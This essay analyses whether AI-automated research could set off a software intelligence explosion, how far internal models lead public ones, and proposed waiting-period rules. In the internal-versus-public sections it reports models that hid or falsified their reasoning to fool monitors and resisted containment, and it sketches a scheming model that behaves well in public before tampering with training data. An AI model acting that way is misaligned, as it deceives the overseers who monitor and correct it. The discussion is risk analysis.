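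Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between two other estimates. One, based on training efficiency, was eight months but left out improvements made after the main training run. The other, based on running costs, was about four months but included some savings from cheaper hardware. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which would put *r* above 1.

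The estimates in the September 2026 warning come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields start below it, at 0.73 and 0.38, so the data for those fields are also compatible with a feedback loop that dies out.

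Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these measurements are poor. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in modern language models, which came largely from work on computer vision. For software efficiency they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Chan and colleagues add that researchers' access to computing power was growing very quickly in the same years. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may therefore be due to greater computing power, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates ignore progress made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which would make them too low.

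Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. With that weighting, OpenAI's combined research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which implies an *r* of about 0.96.

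### The warning's tenfold calculation

Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b*. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, so the next two doublings would take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, software would be roughly 360 times as efficient and the growth rate would be ten times its starting value. A year's worth of progress at the current pace would then take about five weeks.

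The calculation starts only once AI has taken over all AI research, so it does not predict a tenfold pace by early 2028. It also holds *a* and *b* constant throughout a 360-fold improvement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software can't get more efficient forever, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. For simplicity, the equation leaves out shortages of chips and data.

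The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the current pace and assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would not by itself speed anything up.

The value of 1.40 for *a* is suspicious, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Lowering *a* to 1 while keeping *r* the same lengthens the wait from 17 months to about 23. Starting with Forethought's doubling time of six months, and changing nothing else, has about the same effect. With *b* at 0.5, the wait is about 31 months. These changes matter to a company or government trying to prepare, but all of them still lead to an explosion. Lowering *r* has a much larger effect. At an *r* of 1.1, with the warning's value for *b*, progress takes about five years to reach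 a tenfold pace, and at 0.96 it never does.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reaches a more alarming date. Her argument starts before full automation, with the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. She reasons that as models improve, they will speed up researchers more, which will bring still better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, she says, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

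The warning uses past data to estimate whether the gains would compound, whereas Cotra's one-year figure applies only if they would. But her extrapolation gives a more realistic picture of how an explosion might begin, because companies are automating research gradually and are still buying chips.

Her argument also suggests checking whether labor uplift is rising fast enough, since it has to keep rising just to maintain a faster pace. If labor and experiment compute have equal weight, as Cotra assumes, the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI imply that uplift must grow almost ninefold a year, doubling about every four months, to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace. Further acceleration requires even faster growth.

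The AI Futures Project derived a doubling time of three and a half months from staff surveys, which would be barely fast enough to sustain a doubled pace. Kokotajlo's five months would be too slow. Both figures are for coding, which AI has sped up more than other research work. So if Anthropic's models are still improving at the doubled pace in late 2027, that will be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than the original doubling was, unless the company has also started adding compute faster.

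### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the explosion would add research labor without adding chips. If a company had a thousand times as much research labor and the same computing power, each AI researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but they would still have to test their ideas, often in very large models.

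Evidence from past discoveries supports this worry. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson described research by his team at the University of Chicago's XLab. He reported that the algorithms that improve capabilities most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. If that continues, a company short of chips would mostly find the smaller improvements.

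How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company minimizing its costs will use about *σ*% more chips per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1, so enough labor can make up for a lack of chips, and complements when *σ* is below 1, so the scarce input limits what the other can achieve. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which Cotra uses, sets *σ* to exactly 1.

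Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If *σ* is above 1, the original condition still applies, so progress accelerates without limit when *r* exceeds 1. If *σ* equals 1, *r* multiplied by labor's weight must exceed 1. If *σ* is below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI's help.

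They estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which, taken at face value, means that the companies could readily substitute computing power for researchers.

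Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power as an input with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Computing power got cheaper, but the best models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay. The companies kept buying experiments anyway, which suggests that labor could not replace them. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

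The two versions thus lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version's estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of compute in another way, *σ* fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

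Even the middle case undermines the warning's calculation. Ho and Whitfill point out that if the Cobb-Douglas formula is right and compute has two-thirds of the weight, a company with a fixed supply of chips gets only a third of the returns they had estimated. All their estimates then fall below 1. The table shows the effective *r* for several weights.

| Weight on labor | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1.9 |
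|---|---|---|---|
| One (chips impose no limit) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| Two-thirds | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| One-third (Ho and Whitfill's estimate) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The equal weights behind Cotra's tenfold labor uplift therefore also imply that software alone would not sustain an explosion at any of these values of *r*. Someone who uses the formula to infer a huge uplift from METR's report has to either accept that or explain why the formula stops applying once AI takes over.

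However, it is artificial to assume a fixed stock of chips, and the outcome changes if compute grows. Suppose *r* is 1.2, the weights are equal, and the company keeps adding computing power both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Progress then speeds up until software efficiency doubles three times for every doubling of compute, and levels off at that pace. This would be a large and lasting speed-up, though not an explosion, compared with OpenAI's recent past, when software efficiency and compute grew at roughly similar rates.

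### Forethought's replies

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Algorithmic improvements have historically done this for both training runs and experiments of a given quality. If that continues, each gain in efficiency gives a company more AI researchers and more experiments, so both inputs grow together and the full *r* applies.

The reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size as before. If experiments instead have to grow along with the best models, the reply fails, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training runs in the same proportion, so the company can run no more near-full-scale tests than before. This is why Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ so much, and why the reliability of small experiments is one of the most important unknowns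 in the debate.

Companies already use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Better automated researchers might learn to predict from even smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size becomes as informative as a full-sized one, the company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. A single improvement of this kind would not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, because the automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small runs.

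Another reply is that even if labor and compute are complements, the limit may bind only after a large speed-up. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers a *σ* of about 0.83, slightly on the skeptics' side of the threshold. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. This ceiling is very sensitive to *σ*. If labor and compute start with equal weight, it is 32 times at a *σ* of 0.83, four times at 0.67 and two times at 0.5.

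Even a temporary burst below that ceiling could be dangerous. Suppose software progress jumps to 30 times its current pace, effort then stays at its maximum, and *b* is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last, but the first ten would still take only about eleven months, compared with 45 at the current pace. If *b* is about 1, as in the warning, the burst would be almost over after five doublings, but those five would take less than five months instead of nearly two years.

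These figures are upper limits, because no company will have unlimited AI labor. Even so, they show that a *σ* below 1 isn't enough to rule out a dangerous acceleration. Whitfill and Wu's condition is about growth that accelerates without limit, but a burst that ends within a year could also overwhelm a company's security staff or a government trying to write rules.

### Tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months

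The warning's equation assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and do it no faster than before, research can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. If they have to do a hundredth, the limit is 100 times. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as automating the first 90% does. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to hand over. Plausible examples are choosing questions and noticing a failed approach, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests did badly.

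A bottleneck of this kind doesn't have to stop an explosion as long as it keeps shrinking. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models an economy in which advances in one field of research make other fields more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for instance, which in turn help people write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even while some tasks resist automation, though whether automation will be fast enough is an open question.

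Training time also limits the loop. A discovery does not improve the models that do the research until it is incorporated into them, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time each cycle of the loop takes the "generation time", and argues that it has been neglected in other models of intelligence explosions.

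The warning's equation has no generation time, so each improvement instantly strengthens the workforce. If the doublings continued to shorten by the same proportion, software efficiency would become infinite after 19 months, two months after the pace reached ten times its starting value. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in this way unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, progress can still be faster than exponential.

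A delay makes a large difference to the warning's numbers. If improvements reach the AI researchers only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the pace after 18 months is about twice the starting pace instead of more than ten times. Reaching ten times takes a little over three years, and by then software would have to be more than a million times as efficient as at the start, which may be impossible.

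Companies can shorten the delay by improving an existing model with further training or better tools, or by making it cheaper to run, without retraining it from scratch. More efficient training also lets them reach a given level of capability sooner, although a company that uses all the gain to build a more capable model will wait as long as before. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these methods can achieve. Long training runs could also make progress more abrupt. If research reached ten times its current pace while each training run still took three months, each new model would incorporate about two and a half years of progress at the current rate.

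Data is another possible constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. A lack of data limits AI research less than biology and other fields where AI must learn from the real world, because agents can change a training method, run it and learn from the result.

### What would settle the question

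According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Supporters of the short-timeline view can therefore point out that none of these brakes is visible yet. But this is weak evidence about full automation, because people still did much of the work during the period METR studied and Anthropic's computing power kept growing as usual. A shortage of chips that appears only once labor has grown a thousandfold relative to them would not have shown up under those conditions.

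CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported in January 2026 that experts had reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. It warned that new evidence might not do much to settle the disagreement, because each side interprets it using different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who believes that chips will eventually limit progress can accept every number in METR's report and still expect the acceleration to stop later.

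Ho and Whitfill want experiments that test the assumptions directly. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they discover, to learn how well labor substitutes for chips. It could test how often methods that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones. It could also measure how much of recent software progress came from better data, since an explosion is less likely if data drove most of that progress. The most informative tests need as much computing power as a leading model, so hardly anyone outside the leading companies could run them.

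Whitfill and Wu would not have needed their weakest assumption if companies had reported their research spending, as Chan and colleagues want them to. Until someone collects such figures, forecasters have little evidence on which to base a probability. Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that the world needs a plan in either case.

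## How far internal models could pull ahead of public ones

The capability gap depends on how long a company keeps its models to itself and how much progress it makes in that time:

capability gap = calendar gap × pace of progress

Suppose a company releases every model three months after its staff start using it widely. At the pace of research before AI contributed much to it, the public is three months of progress behind. If research goes twice as fast, the gap grows to six months of progress at the old pace. If it goes ten times as fast, the gap grows to 30 months, even though the company waits no longer than before to release its models.

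A forecast of how much automation will speed up AI research is also a forecast of how far internal models will lead public ones. If research becomes ten times faster, a company that wants to keep its lead at three months of old-pace progress has to release each model about nine days after its staff get it. That leaves little time for safety tests, so a rapid acceleration would probably widen the lead even at a company that wanted to be open.

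The formula is a simplification. If progress speeds up during the three months, the formula should use the average pace over that time. New models also arrive at intervals, so the real gap jumps when employees get one and shrinks when customers do. A measurement on a single day can therefore be much larger or smaller than the usual lead.

### Anthropic's lead in 2026

In a November 2026 forum post, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton dealt with this problem by averaging over many days. Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which dates each internal version from the day when most employees could use it, and compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. It is 5.4 if the calculation allows for a period in the summer when Anthropic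 had to withdraw its best public model, and another variant gives 4.5.

A five-point lead is about two months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of roughly 29 points a year, or four months at its earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If METR is right that the pace has doubled, a return to the earlier pace with the same release schedule would cut the measured lead by about half.

The estimate compares Anthropic's internal models with Anthropic's public ones, so it would overstate the lead over public models in general whenever another company had a better one on sale. It would understate the lead if small teams used a model before most employees could, or if METR's chart left out the strongest versions. The average also begins when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached most of the staff. That model was an unusually large improvement, so an average that began a few months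 earlier might be smaller.

The Mythos models show how long a single gap can last. Most Anthropic employees could use the early version in late February. Anthropic published test results about a month after it deployed Mythos Preview internally, but it never put that model on general sale. The public first got a model of the same class when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, about 15 weeks after most employees got the early version. During those weeks, Anthropic released two less capable models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which helps explain why the average capability gap was smaller than 15 weeks of progress.

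By then, 15 weeks was already long for the industry. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety organization Redwood Research, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Companies have since tended to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Buck guessed that working inside a leading company is about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future, and employees he asked gave similar answers. His estimate covers everything an insider learns, including how the company trains its models and handles safety problems. He thought early knowledge of capabilities had become a fairly small part of that.

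These estimates of the lead come from different methods, and all fall between two and four months. None covers the last two months of 2026, when reports from inside the companies became more alarming.

### Why the same model can do more inside the company

Even when customers get the same model that employees use, a public release does not fully close the gap, partly because of safeguards. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. Safeguards against hacking had interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Earlier in the summer, many users had complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Outside testers found that its weights had not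 changed, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Computing budgets may matter more. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer or try many approaches, and a company can give its own researchers far more computing time for this than it could profitably sell. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives this as a reason OpenAI's public models once seemed far ahead on long tasks. Anthropic and Google rarely released models that took many minutes to answer, though CivAI was sure they had such models.

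According to Patel's summary of a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, Anthropic's own use of Claude had grown to about a third of all Claude use, from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. If a company with 5,000 employees and 100 million customers accounted for a third of its model's use, the average employee would use the model 10,000 times as much as the average customer, counting the agents that work for them. The firm also estimated that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude together took more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power.

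This advantage depends little on how long a company waits to release a model. A company that released every model on the day its staff got it could still run a million copies on its own research, which no customer could afford to do.

### Why companies might hold models back for longer

In an essay published on December 2, 2026, Patel expects fear of a political backlash, as well as the routine work of preparing a release, to lengthen the calendar gap. He thinks AI will start to do some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two. If every new model then threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that each release will provoke the government or the public. They can avoid most of that reaction by using the model only for research.

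Patel also argues that reaching superintelligence first would earn a company far more than "a bit more usage" of its current models. He describes the leading developers as companies devoted to self-improving AI that happen to serve customers, and expects that they will eventually no longer need those customers.

The argument that a company would be tempted to withhold its best model is persuasive if the company is sure of its lead and its funding, but weaker if it still has to pay for next year's chips. The political argument could also favor release, because lawmakers might react more harshly to learning that a company was hiding a far more capable model than to an ordinary release.

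Safety concerns give companies another reason to delay releasing models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills, of Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the systems that monitored them. Employees were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

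Mills's sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some public evidence supports the claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Mills's report could also be consistent with Brinton's average of five points, which ends in late September. The gap could have grown considerably by late November, or the internal models could be much better at mathematics and hacking than at the full range of tasks in the index.

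Six days after Mills's story, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases widens the gap if internal work continues as before. If that work runs at twice the old pace, each month of the pause adds two months of old-pace progress to the company's lead. But Anthropic also slowed some of its internal work. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists measures including delaying the main training run of its next model from November to at least January and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The release pause lasts until the company has better filters against misuse. Anthropic has given no date for that, so it is not yet clear how much the gap will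 grow.

Some of the people Mills interviewed would permanently keep the strongest models inside the companies and let customers benefit through products built on them, for example in science or business. Outsiders would then learn less about the models than they do now. Buck had already noticed a mild version of this, since people who use a finished research tool instead of the model behind it often can't tell what the model is doing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

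### What pushes companies to release

Competition is the main reason the gap has shortened since GPT-4 and o1. If two companies are about equally good and one holds back its models for six months, customers will see its rival pull ahead and may switch. Buck thinks this is why OpenAI can no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. But he warns that the pressure could ease if one company gets solidly ahead, for instance because AI speeds up its research more than its rivals' research.

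How the speed-up affects the calendar gap depends on which companies get it. If every leading company doubles its pace at about the same time, competition for customers may keep the calendar gap short while the capability gap doubles. If only one company speeds up, it can wait longer to release its models, so both the calendar gap and the pace of progress increase. A company that went from a three-month gap at the old pace to a six-month gap at twice the pace would have four times the capability lead.

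AI companies' need for money also gives them a reason to release new models. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Investors who pay such prices expect sales to grow, but a company can grow for a while by selling the models it has already released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the paused release, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading.

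One morning of trading is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a year without new models, and Anthropic had announced several other measures at the same time. Still, it is some evidence that investors won't immediately punish a company for holding back models. Pressure to release models is likely to build only when a rival's public models become clearly better, which could take months. If progress is very fast, a few months may be all that matters.

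### When a government delays a release

Governments can unintentionally widen the gap between internal and public models. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark when Fable 5 was released, but that a US export-control directive forced it offline three days later. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare.

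The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks but raised Brinton's seven-month average from about 5 points to 5.4, so the gap must have grown by something like four points during that time. Anthropic's customers had to go back to Opus 4.8, while the company had already had months to use models of the stronger class in its research.

When the government removed Fable 5, the wider public lost less than Anthropic's customers did. On the public index, the ECI, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 158.3, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on sale since April, scored 161.3. By this measure, people could still buy a model as capable as Fable 5. The index combines many skills into one number, though, so Fable 5 may have been well ahead in some of them.

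A delay of fixed length matters more as research speeds up. A 30-day review before release sets the public back by one month of progress at today's pace, by the equivalent of two months if the pace doubles, and by ten if it rises tenfold. If the review covers only the release, the company can use the model for research while the review is under way. To address this, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or deploying it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's internal deployment as well as its release.

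### A lead over the public and a lead over rivals

A company can be far ahead of the public without being ahead of its competitors. If three companies each have an unreleased model of about the same strength, the public is behind all of them, but none can easily use its model to dominate the others. Each could use its model to defend itself against the others' agents. Of the two routes to disaster in the Apollo report, only the one in which a few executives gain unmatched power requires a lead over rivals. A loss of control can happen without that lead, because a model can corrupt its successor even if a rival has an equally good model.

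Leads over rivals have been short in recent years. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. This is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

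If Anthropic's internal models are about two months ahead of its public ones, and the best closed models are four months ahead of the best downloadable ones, people who rely on downloadable models may be about six months behind Anthropic's staff. The gaps in points can't be added this way, because the AECI and the ECI use different scales.

Public rankings like Epoch AI's can understate a company's lead because they count from a model's release and miss the time when only the company had it. Buck dates o1's secret period from November 2023, when an early version existed under the name Q*, to its release in September 2024. Adding the three months o1 spent at the top of the public ranking, OpenAI may have led in reasoning for more than a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the early version was presumably weaker than o1 and a rival may have secretly had a similar method.

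Unreleased models can also hide a company's current lead over its rivals. In mid-April 2026, the best standard models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed by little more than a point on the ECI. Yet *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal assessment of the industry, estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and considerably more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. It attributes the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI partly to the quality of their best internal models. If that is right, the company with the best internal models could be increasing its lead while public scores remain close.

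Developers of downloadable models probably train them partly on the outputs of closed models, which lets the developers copy some abilities without discovering the methods behind them. Buck therefore thinks these developers are further behind in their methods than the gap in capabilities suggests. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, these developers would have less to copy, and a four-month lag might grow quickly.

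### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Amodei and Patel both want to limit how a company uses a new model in research. Amodei's proposal would mainly slow progress, while Patel's would also prevent a company from doing its research with a model that the public has never used.

Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for small parts of the work for years, so he proposes a waiting period to separate that use from full automation. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment, still allows safety and security work with the new model.

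The main objection is that the wait would cause little delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. The table shows their median or central estimates.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
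|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because the company's agents continue the research during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delays accumulate because each late model also delays the next one, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is still far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. The results come from versions of the same forecasting model, so they are not independent evidence, and Lifland calls his estimates highly uncertain.

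Häggström reaches a similar conclusion about the 14-day version with simpler arithmetic. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland considers the commitment useful practice, but he wants a much longer wait and would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

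The 60-day wait would have more effect if research became much faster. Before any speedup, a 60-day-old model is two months of progress behind the newest one. If research were ten times faster, it would be behind by what used to take 20 months. The rule would therefore slow progress only a little at first, and more as an intelligence explosion got under way. It would also set a minimum generation time in Ord's analysis, which would rule out the most extreme kind of runaway growth.

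A company could still get around the waiting rule. The rule applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait covers even small improvements. Capabilities research is also hard to separate from other work. A new model that spends its first two months fixing security flaws may rewrite software the company uses to train the next one.

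Amodei's rule does not require the company to release anything, so after 90 days, a model that no outsider has used could start to build its successor.

### Patel's amendment

Patel would let a company use a model to help build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. He doesn't want to force companies to release every model they train, and he would give them time to add safeguards. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to catch up. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable, the more restricted counterpart of Mythos, had been public for at least 90 days.

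He says a company that uses a model for research but considers it too dangerous to release is like someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. Under his rule, the company would have to fix the model or do without it. He also expects public use to reveal flaws that the company's own tests missed, show voters and governments how capable AI has become, and make it harder for a single company to gain power in secret.

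A week earlier, Brinton had suggested a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. The rule has no waiting period, so a company could start using a model for research on the day it released it. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself, but thinks it would be clear, would not badly hurt the companies' revenue, and would let the United States stay ahead of China.

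A public trial might reveal less than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the amendment but doubts that three months without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. The doubt is reasonable. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet gives a model no chance to tamper with training data. If the public version refuses to do AI research, as Patel allows, customers will never see how it behaves in the job that worries him most. A scheming model could also behave well in public and wait for access to the company's systems.

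The amendment would also encourage companies to rush safety testing. Because the 90 days begin at release, each extra week of testing beforehand would delay the company's research by a week. Amodei's wait begins when training ends, so a company could spend those months testing the model without falling further behind. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring certain tests before release, but they would then have to resist pressure from companies that want the 90 days to begin sooner.

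Misuse is the most obvious risk. If Mills's sources are right, the companies already have models that they don't know how to release safely, and the amendment would encourage them to try. If they failed, the rule could become an open-ended pause on using new models for research. A company would find that hard to accept if foreign rivals faced no such limit. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day wait would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. Earlier releases would also give developers of downloadable models more outputs to learn from.

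Either proposal would need someone outside the company to check which model is doing which work. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Without them, a regulator could confirm that a model had been on sale for 90 days but would have to rely on the company's account of what its agents had been doing during that time.

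## How the comparison between internal and public risk shifts with the forecast

Patel's amendment would lower the risk from internal use by accepting more risk from public use. Whether that is a good trade depends on how large the two risks are, and nobody has measured either. A simple formula with invented numbers can still show how the answer changes with the forecast:

internal risk = *B* + *p* × *L*

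*B* is the expected harm from internal use even if AI research never takes off, for example from stolen weights, malicious employees or agents that attack other companies. *p* is the chance of an uncontrolled takeoff during internal use, meaning an intelligence explosion in which people lose control of the AI or a few people use it to seize power. *L* is the harm such a takeoff would cause. Public risk, *P*, is the expected harm from public use over the same period, say the next ten years.

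Suppose *B* is 1, *L* is 100 and *P* is 10, in arbitrary units. If *p* is 1%, internal risk is 2, a fifth of public risk. If *p* is 10%, internal risk is 11, slightly above public risk. If *p* is 50%, internal risk is 51. The two risks are equal when *p* is 9%, which is (*P* − *B*) ÷ *L*.

### What each forecast implies

A forecaster's value of *p* combines three judgments: how likely companies are to automate AI research fully within the period, how likely automation is to set off an explosion, and how likely people are to lose control of it. The table multiplies invented values for these three probabilities, with public risk at 10 throughout.

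| Forecast | Full automation | Explosion follows | Control fails | *p* | Internal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late automation | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 3.5 |
| Early automation, explosion unlikely | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| Early automation, explosion likely | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | 37 |

Internal risk exceeds public risk only if an explosion is likely. The two skeptical forecasts give similar results, but new evidence could change them by very different amounts. If a company proved tomorrow that it had fully automated its research, someone who had expected late automation would have to raise *p* to 25% and internal risk to 26, while someone who doubts that an explosion would follow would raise internal risk only from 5.5 to 6. New evidence could therefore easily overturn the case for worrying more about public use if that case rests on skepticism about timing alone, especially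 after METR's findings at Anthropic.

People who expect AI's effects to come slowly might accept a high *p* but dispute *L*. If the need for factories, permits and human cooperation limited the harm to 10 instead of 100, internal risk would equal public risk only when *p* reached 90%.

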